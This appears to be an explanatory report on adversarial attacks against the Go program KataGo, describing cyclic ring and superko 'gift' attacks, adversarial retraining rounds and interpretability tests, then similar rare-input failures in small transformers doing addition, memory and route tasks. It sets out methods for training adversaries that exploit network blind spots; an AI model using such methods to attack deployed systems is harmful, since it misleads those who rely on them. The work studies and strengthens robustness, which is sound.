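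Wu estimates that large loops without some other source of safety occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. In top professional play, he says, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. Posting as lightvector, he noted that many of these looped groups survive anyway, so a miscount may not matter, and training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better method. He is more than 70% confident that his account is broadly right, and he expects convolution and scarce data to be the main causes even if the details are wrong.

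### Liberties or eyes

KataGo's inputs complicate the liberty version of this hypothesis. They give the network the correct count for groups with up to three liberties, including the ring in the illustration. A miscount could therefore matter only for rings with more than three, and the inputs should correct it as the ring loses liberties. Yet KataGo often stays confident until one move before the capture.

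Miscounted eyes would explain this better. If the network counts two eyes in a ring, a low liberty count doesn't indicate danger. Wu also favours studying eyes. In comments on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero, he reported that the networks he had tested seemed to misjudge eyes in exactly the same way. Eyes are also easier to study because a network only has to count to two.

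No fixed number of liberties makes a group safe. Strong players care about how many moves a capture would take, which Wu calls "fighting liberties". A group with two liberties may take three moves to capture if the opponent has to make a preparatory move first. The number of moves can also depend on which enemy group the group is racing against. A researcher who looked inside the network for a plain liberty count might therefore not find one.

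In an interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu described another rule that fails on loops. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is normally false, so the opponent can eventually force the group to fill it in. In a loop, such an eye can be real because the stones beside it are also connected around the loop. But a network that relied on this rule would underestimate how safe looped groups are, whereas KataGo loses to the adversary because it overestimates their safety. The rule may explain other errors with loops, but it can't explain these defeats on its own. Wu also said that people are still not entirely sure why networks make this kind of mistake.

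### Breaking the ring with one or two stones

The LessWrong post questions whether miscounting fully explains the failure, since KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports his view, because it suggests that the error comes from the loop rather than the inside liberties. He had edited many of the misjudged positions so that the surrounding group no longer linked back to itself, while the group inside it remained trapped. KataGo then judged them correctly. It made no difference whether most of the liberties were outside the ring or shared with the group inside.

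Wang and colleagues made the comparison stricter with minimal pairs, which are pairs of positions that differ as little as possible.

| Source of the position | Change | Status of the large group |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand, with few possible moves | Swap the colours of two adjacent stones | Dead in both versions |
| One author's game against KataGo | Change the colour of one stone | Dead in both versions |
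| Adapted from a game against the adversary | Move one stone by one point | Alive in both versions |

In each pair of positions, one contains a complete ring and the other doesn't. This difference doesn't affect the group's liberties or the best moves, and it changes the score by at most one point. A player who understood the position would evaluate both similarly. Many versions of KataGo's network, playing without search, evaluated the positions in the first two pairs very differently depending on whether the ring was complete.

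This is the best evidence that rings themselves cause the error. Large groups, crowded boards and positions unlike those in training could all cause errors too, but both versions of a pair have these features to almost the same degree. Closing the ring also changes the network's evaluation when it shouldn't, so the network isn't simply failing to detect rings. The change is what one would expect if a count kept going around the loop.

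The pairs don't show that this is what happens, though, because any process that treated a closed loop as a sign of safety would produce the same result. The simplest version of the hypothesis also fits badly with a case Wang's team found, in which KataGo misjudged a ring with one stone missing. If only touching stones counted as connected, that shape would be a line. The network may treat stones as connected when the opponent can't separate them, as human players do, but that is a further assumption.

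Wu's account can be tested more precisely by varying the length of the ring. A message that can travel 36 steps goes three times round a ring of 12 stones but only once round a ring of 36. If the network does nothing to correct for this, it should overcount the liberties of shorter rings more, down to the size at which it can process the whole shape at once. Someone could build rings of different lengths with the same number of liberties and compare the errors.

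### What changes inside the network

Wang's team also looked at the network's activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to its answer. In the version they attacked, most layers produce 256 channels, each a grid with one number for every point on the board. They compared the attacked version with four earlier and four later ones, using the position with a complete ring from the author's game. The last two versions had trained on extra positions with rings.

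All nine networks behaved similarly up to about layer 11. The most recent network then began to differ from the one under attack, especially around layers 21 and 22. When the team averaged each channel over the board, both networks with the extra training separated from the rest after layer 21. The other networks had changed less over similar amounts of ordinary training. This suggests that learning about rings mostly changed the later layers, but only two networks had this training and the comparison used a single position.

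The clearest differences appeared at layer 26 in two or three channels, chiefly those the team labelled M4 and K15. The values in these channels differed across the entire board between the attacked network and the most recent one. The same channels stood out when Wang and colleagues compared a complete ring with a broken one in the attacked network alone. This happened in all three minimal pairs, but more faintly in the one where the group was alive. As a control, the team moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, without affecting the ring or the state of the game. M4 and K15 then showed nothing unusual.

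The control shows that moving a stone isn't enough to produce the effect, but the channels could still be tracking KataGo's general estimate of who is winning. That would explain why the numbers changed across the whole board and why, as the team noticed, their sign depended on whose turn it was. It would also explain why the difference was fainter when the group was alive, since closing the ring should then affect the estimate less. A further control could use a pair without a ring, in which moving one stone changes who is winning. If M4 and K15 differed just as much there, the channels would probably be tracking that estimate.

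The study therefore shows where the effect appears in the network, but not the algorithm that produces it. Wang and colleagues say the error may start before layer 26, and they suggest intervening on the channels. One way to do this is activation patching, which means running the network on the complete ring but replacing one channel's values with those from the broken ring. If KataGo then stopped overrating the group, the channel would be part of the cause. If nothing changed, the channel might only reflect a result computed elsewhere.

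*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* used methods of this kind to study ladders and found that one channel, very early in Leela Zero's network, was overwhelmingly important for detecting stones that would break a ladder. The team chose Leela Zero because KataGo receives ladder results as inputs. They suggested studying the cyclic attack next but did not find a mechanism for it. More recent research has used these programs for other purposes. For example, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's predictions of who will own each point to measure how strongly groups affect each other. This describes the positions but not how the network reaches its predictions.

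### How much search it takes to repair a position

A failure that disappears with a little more search may be an ordinary oversight. To test this for rings, Wang's team gave KataGo more visits in the ten lost positions described earlier and in another six, where the fatal mistake came only three moves before the capture. The table shows how many positions it solved at each number of visits.

| Visits | Ten lost positions | Six positions three moves from capture |
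|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

The last of the six positions was still unsolved at 1 million visits, but KataGo found the right move with 2.5 million.

A program that searches more might win more often only because it happens to create fewer rings. Wang and colleagues compare this to people who avoid poisonous mushrooms because they dislike all mushrooms. Testing single, fixed positions avoids this problem with win rates, because the ring is already there and the program has to deal with it.

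The six short traps are more revealing because KataGo doesn't normally need tens of thousands of visits to look three moves ahead. It probably needed them here because its policy gave the important moves very low probabilities and its value network kept rating the ring as safe. To confirm this, someone would have to run the same test on ordinary capturing races equally close to a capture. If those took only a few hundred visits, depth alone could not explain the difference.

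The five positions that defeated KataGo even with 1 billion visits came from games it had already lost with 1 million, so they were probably harder than the others. But 1 billion visits is roughly a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other. Success at 500,000 visits doesn't show that the network understands rings, because a search that reaches the capture no longer depends on the network's judgement of the ring.

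### A Go program without convolutions

Besides Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, Wu tested MiniGo, another reimplementation of AlphaZero, and found that it also badly misjudged rings. All of these programs use convolutional networks, so convolution was an obvious possible cause. But KataGo is not purely local, because Wu added a way for a single layer to combine information from the whole board, as he explained in the Go Magic interview. A summary of the whole board may still not show which stones are connected.

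Tseng and colleagues tested the role of convolution by building a Go program around a vision transformer, a version of the transformer designed for images. Each layer can pass information directly between any two parts of the board, so it doesn't have to travel from neighbour to neighbour. Their network had 16 layers and learned only from games against itself. Training took the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 graphics processor, less than 4% of what KataGo's 2022 network took.

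The program reached roughly the level of the best human players when it used 32,768 visits a move. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, describes three games against professionals in which it used 65,536. The program beat Yilun Yang but lost its first game to Ryan Li after misplaying the Flying Dagger opening, which its training had not specially covered. Li agreed to avoid that opening in the rematch, and the program won.

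The new program was still vulnerable to rings. After the team trained the cyclic adversary further against it, the adversary won 78% of games against the program at 65,536 visits. Without that training, the adversary won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Pelrine also beat the program by hand at 65,536 visits, again by capturing a ring.

The program also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11. Loops can't be very long on a board that size, so the distance that information has to travel is unlikely to explain the error. The original adversary built rings against KataGo, and beat it, only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

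Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution doesn't cause the weakness. The experiment shows that a network can have it without being convolutional. The weakness could still come from counting the same liberties repeatedly, because a transformer can also learn to add up liberties from stone to stone, and nothing in its design stops it from counting one twice. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

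The new program was also weaker than KataGo and had much less training, which may partly explain its failure. Tseng's team leave open whether a much deeper transformer would succeed. They cite another group's work, in which a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) also uses the cyclic adversary to test how well such a mixed network handles information from the whole board.

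KataGo's own transformer networks are stronger and more efficient than all its earlier ones, so running the minimal pairs on them would now be a better test of whether greater strength removes the error. But a good result would be hard to interpret if these networks had learned from KataGo's recent training games, because the developers have deliberately included positions with rings in those games since December 2022.

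### The explanations that remain

Scarce data is the best supported of the remaining explanations. Wu reported that KataGo's judgement of many rings changed dramatically within two months after the developers began starting a few tenths of a percent of its training games from positions with rings. So the network could learn at least some of these cases once it had seen enough of them. Scarcity explains how a bad rule can survive, but we still need to know why the network learned that rule. Scarcity also can't be the whole difference between networks and people. In the Go Magic interview, Wu said that loops confuse human players at first too, but people usually grasp the idea soon after someone explains it.

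Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, but its effect is harder to separate from that of scarce data, because the program's own play determines which positions it learns from. Their new program also trained entirely by self-play, so it doesn't help separate the two. A cleaner test would be to train two networks on the same number of rings, one through self-play and the other through games against varied opponents. If both made the same errors, self-play would matter mainly because it produces so few rings.

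The broadest possibility is that deep learning tends to produce collections of heuristics wherever they work well enough. Wu sees Leela Zero's oversights with large groups as a sign that networks learn "heuristics on top of heuristics" instead of a general way to count liberties. The cyclic adversary's early wins fit this view, since most of the large groups it captured in them were not rings. Rings may therefore be an especially persistent part of a wider weakness with large groups. But an explanation this broad doesn't predict which positions a network will misjudge, so Go experiments alone can hardly test it.

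A missing concept is the most likely explanation for KataGo's failure. In the minimal pairs, a closed loop changes KataGo's evaluation even though nothing important about the position has changed, and extra search often fails to correct the error. Repeated counting is a plausible mechanism, but nobody has yet traced such a count inside the network.

### Steps for diagnosing a failure

The same approach can be used on other models, including those that do arithmetic or answer questions in words.

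1. Describe the suspected mechanism precisely enough to predict which inputs will fail and which similar inputs won't.
2. Build minimal pairs from several sources, and use an oracle to check that the suspected feature is the only important difference.
3. Add two kinds of control. In one, make an equally small change that doesn't affect the feature. In the other, leave the feature out and make a small change that really does alter the right answer.
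4. Test the network on its own first, without search or step-by-step reasoning. Then increase the budget and compare the results with those for ordinary problems of the same depth.
5. Vary the feature by degrees, for example by changing the length of a ring or of a chain of carries, and check whether the errors grow or shrink as the mechanism predicts.
6. Repeat the tests on independently trained models, including at least one with a different architecture.
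7. Find the activations that differ within a pair, copy them from one version to the other, and see whether the answer changes with them.
8. List the other explanations that would produce the same results, and design the next test to separate them.

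## Repairing the Go program and searching again

Repairing KataGo also tests whether it loses because it lacks one distinction. If so, training that supplies the distinction should protect it even from kinds of ring that weren't in the training examples. If the training only adds rules for the rings in those examples, a new search should soon find another kind that beats it. Distinguishing these outcomes takes an adaptive search, in which an adversary trains afresh against the repaired program, because the program should survive a replay of the old attack either way.

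### Training on positions with rings

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic adversary's strategy. Tseng and colleagues call this positional adversarial training. If the capture is close enough for the search to find, the ring-shaped group dies and the game's result corrects the network's estimate. The developers later added other rings that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

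The repair worked against the original cyclic adversary, which had won every game against the 2022 network playing without search. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the May 2023 network, also without search, beat this adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games. Tseng and colleagues report that by December 2023 KataGo never lost to it.

Adaptive searches gave different results. In most of them, the researchers fine-tuned an existing cyclic adversary by continuing its training against the repaired network. Wang and colleagues did this for the May 2023 network, and Tseng's team attacked the later ones. The table's last column includes the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from.

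| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

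The continuous adversary also attacks rings. It is called continuous because the team kept switching to KataGo's latest network while training it. The gift adversary uses a different trick, described below.

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both adversaries to the training games. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. At 512 visits, the gift adversary's win rate had dropped from 91% to zero in 200 games. Tseng's team then trained the big adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. They started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and needed only 293 more days of training on one V100 graphics processor, or about 0.7% of the computation used to train KataGo's May 2024 network. The big adversary's win rate was still rising when they stopped.

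In a game described on the project's web page *Positional adversarial training*, the big adversary beat the May 2024 network playing with 65,536 visits. By move 63 the adversary had built the group that would sit inside the ring. At about move 129 it began to surround KataGo's stones, and it connected its own groups to give them plenty of liberties. KataGo closed the ring at move 198 and could no longer save it after that. The adversary captured the ring at move 233.

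The repairs did not create this weakness. The big adversary also beat older KataGo networks, and it won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The continuous adversary had trained against that network for much longer and won only 27%. The earlier search had therefore missed the weakness to large rings. Pelrine also found the big attack much easier to copy by hand. He used it to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. With the continuous attack, he needed more than 20 attempts against the same network at only 512 visits.

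Some evidence suggests that KataGo learned more than the examples. The continuous adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the repair had left fewer rings that worked against it. KataGo also learned to resist this attack faster than it had the original one. It may have been reusing what it had learned about earlier rings, but similar positions are also easier to memorise.

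### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Positional training depends on people to supply the positions. Tseng's team also tried a more automatic repair, iterated adversarial training, starting from the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. Each round had two steps:

1. Train the victim, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate against that adversary levels off.
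2. Fine-tune the adversary against the new victim until it wins most games at a chosen number of visits or the computing budget runs out.

With 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained on. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games against them. But it rarely reached 100%, and it remained easy to beat when it used very few visits.

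After nine rounds, the final adversary won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its entire training lineage used 26% as much computation as the victim's. All nine adversaries attacked rings, and much of the difference between them was in the group inside the ring. This was a small living group in the first round and a very large one in the second. Later versions involved ko fights, and in the last version the inside group was often a diamond of four stones. Tseng's team say these differences hardly matter to a human, who could almost certainly beat all the attacks after learning to beat one.

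Training the nine victims took the equivalent of 282 days on one V100, compared with 5,114 days for the nine adversaries. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, if researchers could find varied attacks with less computation. The final victim was still superhuman, but it was somewhat weaker than the 2022 network it had started from, losing 66% of their games with both at 4,096 visits.

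The adversaries' results against other victims show how far the repairs carried over. The final adversary won 36% of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits, although it had never trained against that network. So two programs that had learned from different examples still shared a weakness. The continuous adversary won only 5% of games against the final victim. Although no victim had trained on this attack, resistance to it improved over the first four rounds and then levelled off. Iterated training therefore taught the victim something about rings that also applied to ones it had not seen.

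### A fresh attack on the final victim

The final adversary had trained against each earlier victim in turn, which an outside attacker might not be able to do. To imitate such an attacker, the team took an early adversary that mostly didn't build rings and trained it directly against the final victim. This adversary still ended up building rings, and with less than 5% of the victim's training computation, it won 81% of games at 512 visits.

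The new adversary is called the atari adversary because it leaves many of its own stones in atari, which means their group has only one liberty left. It also gets the victim to link its ring with bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones separated by two empty points. If the opponent plays at one of these points, the owner connects the pairs by playing at the other. The joint is normally a strong shape, but using it to connect fills one of the group's own liberties.

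The page *Iterated adversarial training* describes one of these games. The victim formed its first bamboo joint at move 24, and by move 102 it had a large ring. The adversary spent more than 100 moves surrounding it. At move 217 it threatened to split the joints. The victim connected at moves 218 and 220, losing liberties each time, and made the fatal mistake at move 222. The adversary captured the whole ring on the next move. The victim could have captured one of the many adversary stones in atari instead, a defence that an amateur would find.

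This attack depends on the victim searching very little. Its win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits, whereas the original cyclic adversary won 97% of games against the unrepaired KataGo at that setting. Another newly trained adversary, which passed several times at the start of the game, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Without using the intermediate victims, the team did not find an attack that worked well against the final victim at high visits.

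More training might have changed that. The atari adversary had stopped improving, but so had the original cyclic adversary before it learned to beat deep search. The final adversary's 42% shows that effective attacks on the same victim exist at 65,536 visits.

### The gift attack

The gift adversary doesn't need a ring. It started from the same early network as the atari adversary and trained against the December 2023 KataGo. Its trick works as follows:

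1. KataGo adds a stone to one of its own, and the pair has only one liberty.
2. The adversary fills that liberty with a single stone and captures both.
3. KataGo would like to recapture the single stone, but this would restore the board as it was before the gift. Under positional superko, the version of the rule that applies whoever is to move next, the recapture is illegal.
4. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary completes a second eye for a group that should have died.

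*Positional adversarial training* describes one game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. The adversary played several stones inside KataGo's territory, and correct play would have captured them. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless. At move 263, the adversary made one eye at the top of the board, and from then on any gift of stones there would save its whole group. KataGo made that gift at move 344. The adversary captured the two stones at move 345 and secured its second eye at move 347. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but at move 366 it made the same mistake on the left side and lost by 10.5 points.

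KataGo gained nothing from the gifts. Tseng and colleagues point out that the gifts would not have helped it even without superko, that KataGo had trained under superko rules, and that its network has an input marking the moves superko forbids.

Wu examined the network's raw outputs and found that its predictions for these positions don't change when the superko rule changes. This works like a minimal pair, because the stones are the same but the right answer is different. The network receives the rule as an input but doesn't use it where it matters, which fits the definition of a missing concept better than anything yet observed inside the network for rings.

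Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralises. The choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and the gift shape is fairly common in ordinary games, where the moves usually come in a different order and do no harm. He describes the error as a blind spot two or three moves deep, so a little more search corrects it. The adversary's win rate falls sharply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine copied the attack when KataGo had only one visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

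The gift attack also shows that a failed transfer can be misleading. The adversary didn't win any games against the 2022 KataGo, even when that network had only four visits. Yet older KataGo networks also misjudged positions from the gift games when Wu tested them. The adversary had probably learned to set up the trap against only one opponent.

Adding gift positions to KataGo's training stopped this adversary, but that result comes from replaying an old attack. The team next trained the big adversary, starting from a network that already attacked rings, so this training was unlikely to explore new versions of the gift.

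### Did KataGo learn a concept or a longer list of rules?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the repaired programs still fail to represent rings, even after seeing many positions in which the ring decides the game. Their best argument is that people find these positions easy. In the continuous and big attacks, and in the final adversary's attack on the iterated victim, an amateur could save the ring by capturing the group inside it first, because that group has few liberties and no way to escape. The same defense works each time, but the programs learned to defend against one version of the attack and then lost to the next.

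Wu thinks no particular version matters much. Fights around a ring can differ in the size of the ring, the size of its eye if it has one, how firmly its stones are linked, whether the group inside is alive, whether an outside group is in the race, and whether there are ko fights. Six features with three possible values each would give 729 kinds of fight, even ignoring differences in liberties. Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, and some are hard even for professionals after a lifetime of study, but self-play explores them thoroughly and hardly explores rings at all. On this view, the network has many gaps, and an adversary finds one or two of them more or less by chance. Once it is winning, it has little incentive to look for others.

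Wu's account explains why each repair led to another ring attack, so the new attacks shouldn't all be treated as separate discoveries. But the explanation still requires a missing concept, since Wu says that too little of what the network learns from ordinary races carries over to rings. A player that could count a ring's liberties and eyes correctly could treat it like any other large group, and would already know most of what it needed. The successful attacks are evidence that the network lacks this ability because they rely on positions that an amateur handles easily, rather than positions that are hard even for professionals.

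The evidence best fits the explanation that the repairs gave the iterated victim a wider collection of heuristics. It became better at resisting the continuous adversary, which suggests it had learned more than how to recognise its examples. But it still lost 42% of its games to the final adversary at 65,536 visits, so it probably had not learned a general way to judge rings. Win rates are an indirect measure of what the victim learned, because they also depend on the adversary's skill and on how often the victim lets a ring form.

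A more direct test would leave one kind of ring, such as rings with a large eye, out of the repair and then test the network on fixed positions of that kind. Chess researchers did something similar when they trained AlphaZero on fortresses but held back Penrose's position and all its variations. Minimal pairs would make the test stricter. If closing a ring of the omitted kind no longer changed the network's evaluation, the repair would have taught it something general, whereas if the old error remained, the network would have learned only the kinds it had practised.

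### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Tseng's team tested KataGo networks only up to May 2024, and the program has changed a great deal since then. The May 2024 network was also not the strongest available that month. The developers had begun releasing a stronger series of larger networks, which the team left out because its modified software did not support them.

According to KataGo's training website, the project began using a very strong new network for self-play in April 2026. In late August it switched self-play to transformers. The developers reported in September that training was going well, but that training problems had probably left the transformers weaker than they should be. By November, a transformer was the highest-rated network, and the project had generated more than 106 million training games.

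These ratings don't show whether KataGo can now handle rings, because they come from games between KataGo networks. The developers include a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but a ring that all of them misjudge may never affect a result. The change of architecture isn't enough reason to expect a fix either, because the earlier vision-transformer program also lost to rings. An adaptive search could start from the big adversary to look for rings and from the early adversary to look for something new.

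Shin Jin-seo had a two-stone lead and concentrated on territory in his July 2026 wins, so they don't settle the matter. Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, made a more relevant claim in a livestream that August. He said people can beat the best Go programs, even after giving them nine stones, by pretending to be hopeless players and making chaotic moves (三言财经, 2026, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*).

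Ke's description closely matches the earlier research. He mentioned a weak program trained to beat strong ones, and humans who then learned to do the same. Pelrine had already won while giving a nine-stone handicap. But the report gives no game record, program version or number of visits, so it isn't evidence about the 2026 networks. Strange moves alone are also not enough, because Pelrine could set up every visible part of the gift attack at 512 visits and KataGo still didn't offer the stones.

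## Searching for failures in networks trained on arithmetic and algorithms

Networks that do arithmetic or follow simple algorithms are much easier to test than KataGo. Finding KataGo's weaknesses took thousands of days of processor time, and experts had to judge many of the results. By contrast, a short program can check arithmetic and algorithmic answers exactly, and a small network can answer a million questions in one test. People also know the steps of a correct method, so they can work out in advance which inputs need the most steps and look for failures there.

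The search should stay within the input sizes that the network trained on. A network that has only added five-digit numbers may fail on six digits because it never learned to use the extra position. That failure doesn't count against the claim that it can add five-digit numbers.

### How rarely a long carry turns up

Suppose that a network adds two five-digit numbers and that every digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. A column produces a carry if its two digits add up to 10 or more, which is true of 45 of the 100 possible pairs. If the digits add up to exactly 9, which is true of 10 pairs, the column produces a carry only when it receives one. The probability that the units column produces a carry that ripples through all four other columns is therefore

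$$0.45 \times 0.1^4 = 0.000045,$$

or 4.5 in 100,000. One such sum is 55,555 + 44,445 = 100,000. A test of 10,000 random sums contains none of them with probability $(1-0.000045)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.64$. A network that got all of them wrong and everything else right would have an expected score of 99.9955%.

Shorter ripples are more common, as the table shows.

| Columns adding up to 9 that a carry passes through | Share of random sums | Expected number in a test of 10,000 |
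|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 17.4% | 1,739 |
| At least 2 | 1.35% | 135 |
| At least 3 | 0.09% | 9 |
| 4 | 0.0045% | 0.45 |

Sampling by carry length gives every length the same number of test sums. The searcher picks a starting column and gives it one of the 45 digit pairs that produce a carry. The next few columns each get a pair that adds up to 9, and the column after them gets a pair that doesn't. The remaining digits are random, as long as they don't create a longer ripple. Testing 1,000 sums for each length from zero to four takes 5,000 queries and gives a separate failure rate for each length. Only $45 \times 10^4 = 450{,}000$ sums have the longest ripple, so the searcher could test all of them.

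Long ripples need several columns that add up to 9, and those columns might cause errors on their own. A minimal pair can rule this out. The sum 55,555 + 44,444 = 99,999 differs from the earlier example by one digit and has more columns that add up to 9, but no carry. If a network gets this sum right and the earlier one wrong, the ripple is the likely cause.

### Why a one-layer network fails on long carries

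In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) analysed a small network that fails in this way, a transformer with one layer and three attention heads, which move information between positions in the input. They trained it on about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible five-digit sums. The network must write its answer from left to right, starting with the highest digit, whereas people start from the units.

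Quirke and Barez disabled parts of the network and measured which answers got worse. They found that it computes each answer digit separately, and that a digit in the middle of the answer depends on only three columns. For the thousands digit, the heads supply the following information:

- the sum of the two thousands digits, ignoring any carry
- whether the hundreds column produces a carry, adds up to exactly 9, or does neither
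- whether the tens column produces a carry.

There are $10 \times 3 \times 2 = 60$ possible combinations. The authors think the rest of the layer has memorised the right digit for each, but they didn't test this step.

This method works for 45 + 55, where the tens column adds up to 9, the units column produces a carry, and the hundreds digit depends on both. But in 445 + 555, the carry has to travel from the units to the thousands through two columns that each add up to 9. The network doesn't use the units column to compute the thousands digit, so it misses the carry. According to the paper's pseudocode, the answer would be 0 instead of 1,000.

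The analysis predicted this failure, and tests confirmed it. A second network, with a different random start, optimiser and answer format, had the same weakness.

The missing concept is whether a carry will arrive from any lower column. The network detects columns that add up to 9, but it cannot pass a carry through a series of them. This explanation is more precise than anything researchers have established about KataGo and rings, because it predicts which digit of which sum will be wrong.

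Scarce data doesn't explain the failure, because the training set contained extra sums with long ripples. In a follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) report that adding more hard examples sped up training but didn't reduce the final error. Adding heads to the single layer didn't help either, and the smallest design that helped much had two layers with three heads each. KataGo, by contrast, judged many rings much better within two months of training on a few more of them.

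### Later networks that handle long carries

Quirke and colleagues trained 46 small networks on addition, subtraction or both, using numbers of 5 to 15 digits. They made 60% of the training questions harder, for example by changing random digits so that more columns added up to 9. Twenty-nine of the networks made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions.

On a million five-digit sums, a one-layer network like the original made 12,621 mistakes (1.26%), while two networks with two layers made none. If the test sums were uniformly random, 1.35% of them had a carry that passed through at least two columns whose digits add up to 9, so these sums could account for nearly all the mistakes.

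The successful networks assign each column the value 1 if it certainly produces a carry, 0 if it certainly doesn't, and U (uncertain) if its digits add up to 9. They then combine each column's value with the value of the columns below it. If the higher column is 0 or 1, the combined value is the same as that column's. If the higher column is U, the combined value is that of the columns below.

For 445 + 555, the hundreds and tens are both U and the units are 1, so the combined value is 1 and 1 is carried into the thousands digit. The rule works for a row of any length because the units column is never uncertain.

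Experiments tested this account by changing the networks' activations. Switching only the carry that decided an answer digit changed that digit and no others. A five-digit network kept 94% of its accuracy when 48 of its 152 components were kept and the output of the rest was replaced with averages. When 48 random components were kept instead, it lost all its accuracy.

A million random questions are a weaker test for longer numbers. In uniformly random ten-digit sums, a carry passes from the units through all the other columns only 4.5 times in 10 billion, so a million sums would almost certainly include no such case. The paper does show that its networks can solve 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,448, which has such a carry, but a failure rate for each carry length would be more informative. Only an exhaustive test or a proof would show that a network adds every pair correctly.

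Subtraction produced even rarer failures. An early network answered −000000 instead of +000000 when the two numbers were equal. Only about one in a million random six-digit questions has equal numbers, so a typical test would miss the error. The remedy included training on more such questions, but five of the seven networks trained only on subtraction still made between 487 and 6,672 mistakes per million.

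### Remembering a single bit

Addition requires a network to carry one piece of information across several columns. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) reduced this to a task with one bit of memory. In each sequence, every instruction is followed by a bit. "Write" means to store that bit, "ignore" means to disregard it, and "read" means to output the most recently written bit. After "write 1, ignore 0, ignore 0, read", the right answer is 1.

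All the sequences had 512 tokens, or 256 instructions, each with its bit. In training, about 80% of the instructions were "ignore", and the rest were split evenly between "write" and "read". The team tested the networks on sparse sequences with 98% "ignore" instructions and dense sequences with 10%. The training distribution could produce all of these sequences, but it produced most of them extremely rarely.

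For example, when a read comes well into a training sequence, the chance that none of the previous 100 instructions was a write is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. In a sparse sequence, the chance is $0.99^{100}$, or more than one in three.

Transformers could seem perfect on new sequences from the training distribution and still make mistakes on rare sequences. They failed on both sparse and dense sequences, so the distance to the last write can't be the only cause. Error rates also varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random choices, and even between stages of the same run.

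An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a memory as it moves through a sequence, made no mistakes in any of 100 runs, with a twentieth as much training data. A two-layer transformer can also represent a correct solution, so the design is capable of the task.

The team trained 10,625 transformers to find out what reduced the errors. Training on a mixture that included many sparse and dense sequences worked best by far. In 6 of 25 such runs, they found no errors. More ordinary data, longer training and larger networks helped much less.

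Some training techniques cut the errors by a factor of ten or more. Randomly blanking out half of the network's input values during training helped on sparse sequences, as did penalising attention that was spread over many positions. Fixed position codes helped on dense sequences. No technique reliably removed both kinds of error. Concentrating the attention could also cause errors, because some networks then concentrated it on the wrong write.

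These errors are less clear evidence of a missing concept than the carry failures. The transformers answered most reads in sparse sequences correctly, including many that depended on a distant write. They seem to have learned something close to the right rule but to apply it unreliably. Liu and colleagues suggest that similar lapses cause some of large language models' reasoning errors, but they did not test this. Their error rates are for small transformers from 2023 and are weak evidence of how often a current language model would fail.

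### Forcing a taxi to take detours

Testers can reach unusual states by forcing detours, without listing those states in advance. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point and a destination, followed by directions such as north or southeast. One network learned from shortest paths and another from random walks. Without detours, both gave valid routes 99% of the time.

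The team then gave each move in a route a set probability of being replaced by the legal move that the network rated least likely. There was always still a valid route to the destination of fewer than 100 moves, so the network never needed a route longer than those in its training data. The table shows the percentage of routes that were valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of steps | 10% | 50% | 75% |
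|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The team also tried to reconstruct a map from the routes that the random-walk network produced. This map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or had to pass over other streets. The team concluded that the network had not come close to recovering the real street map.

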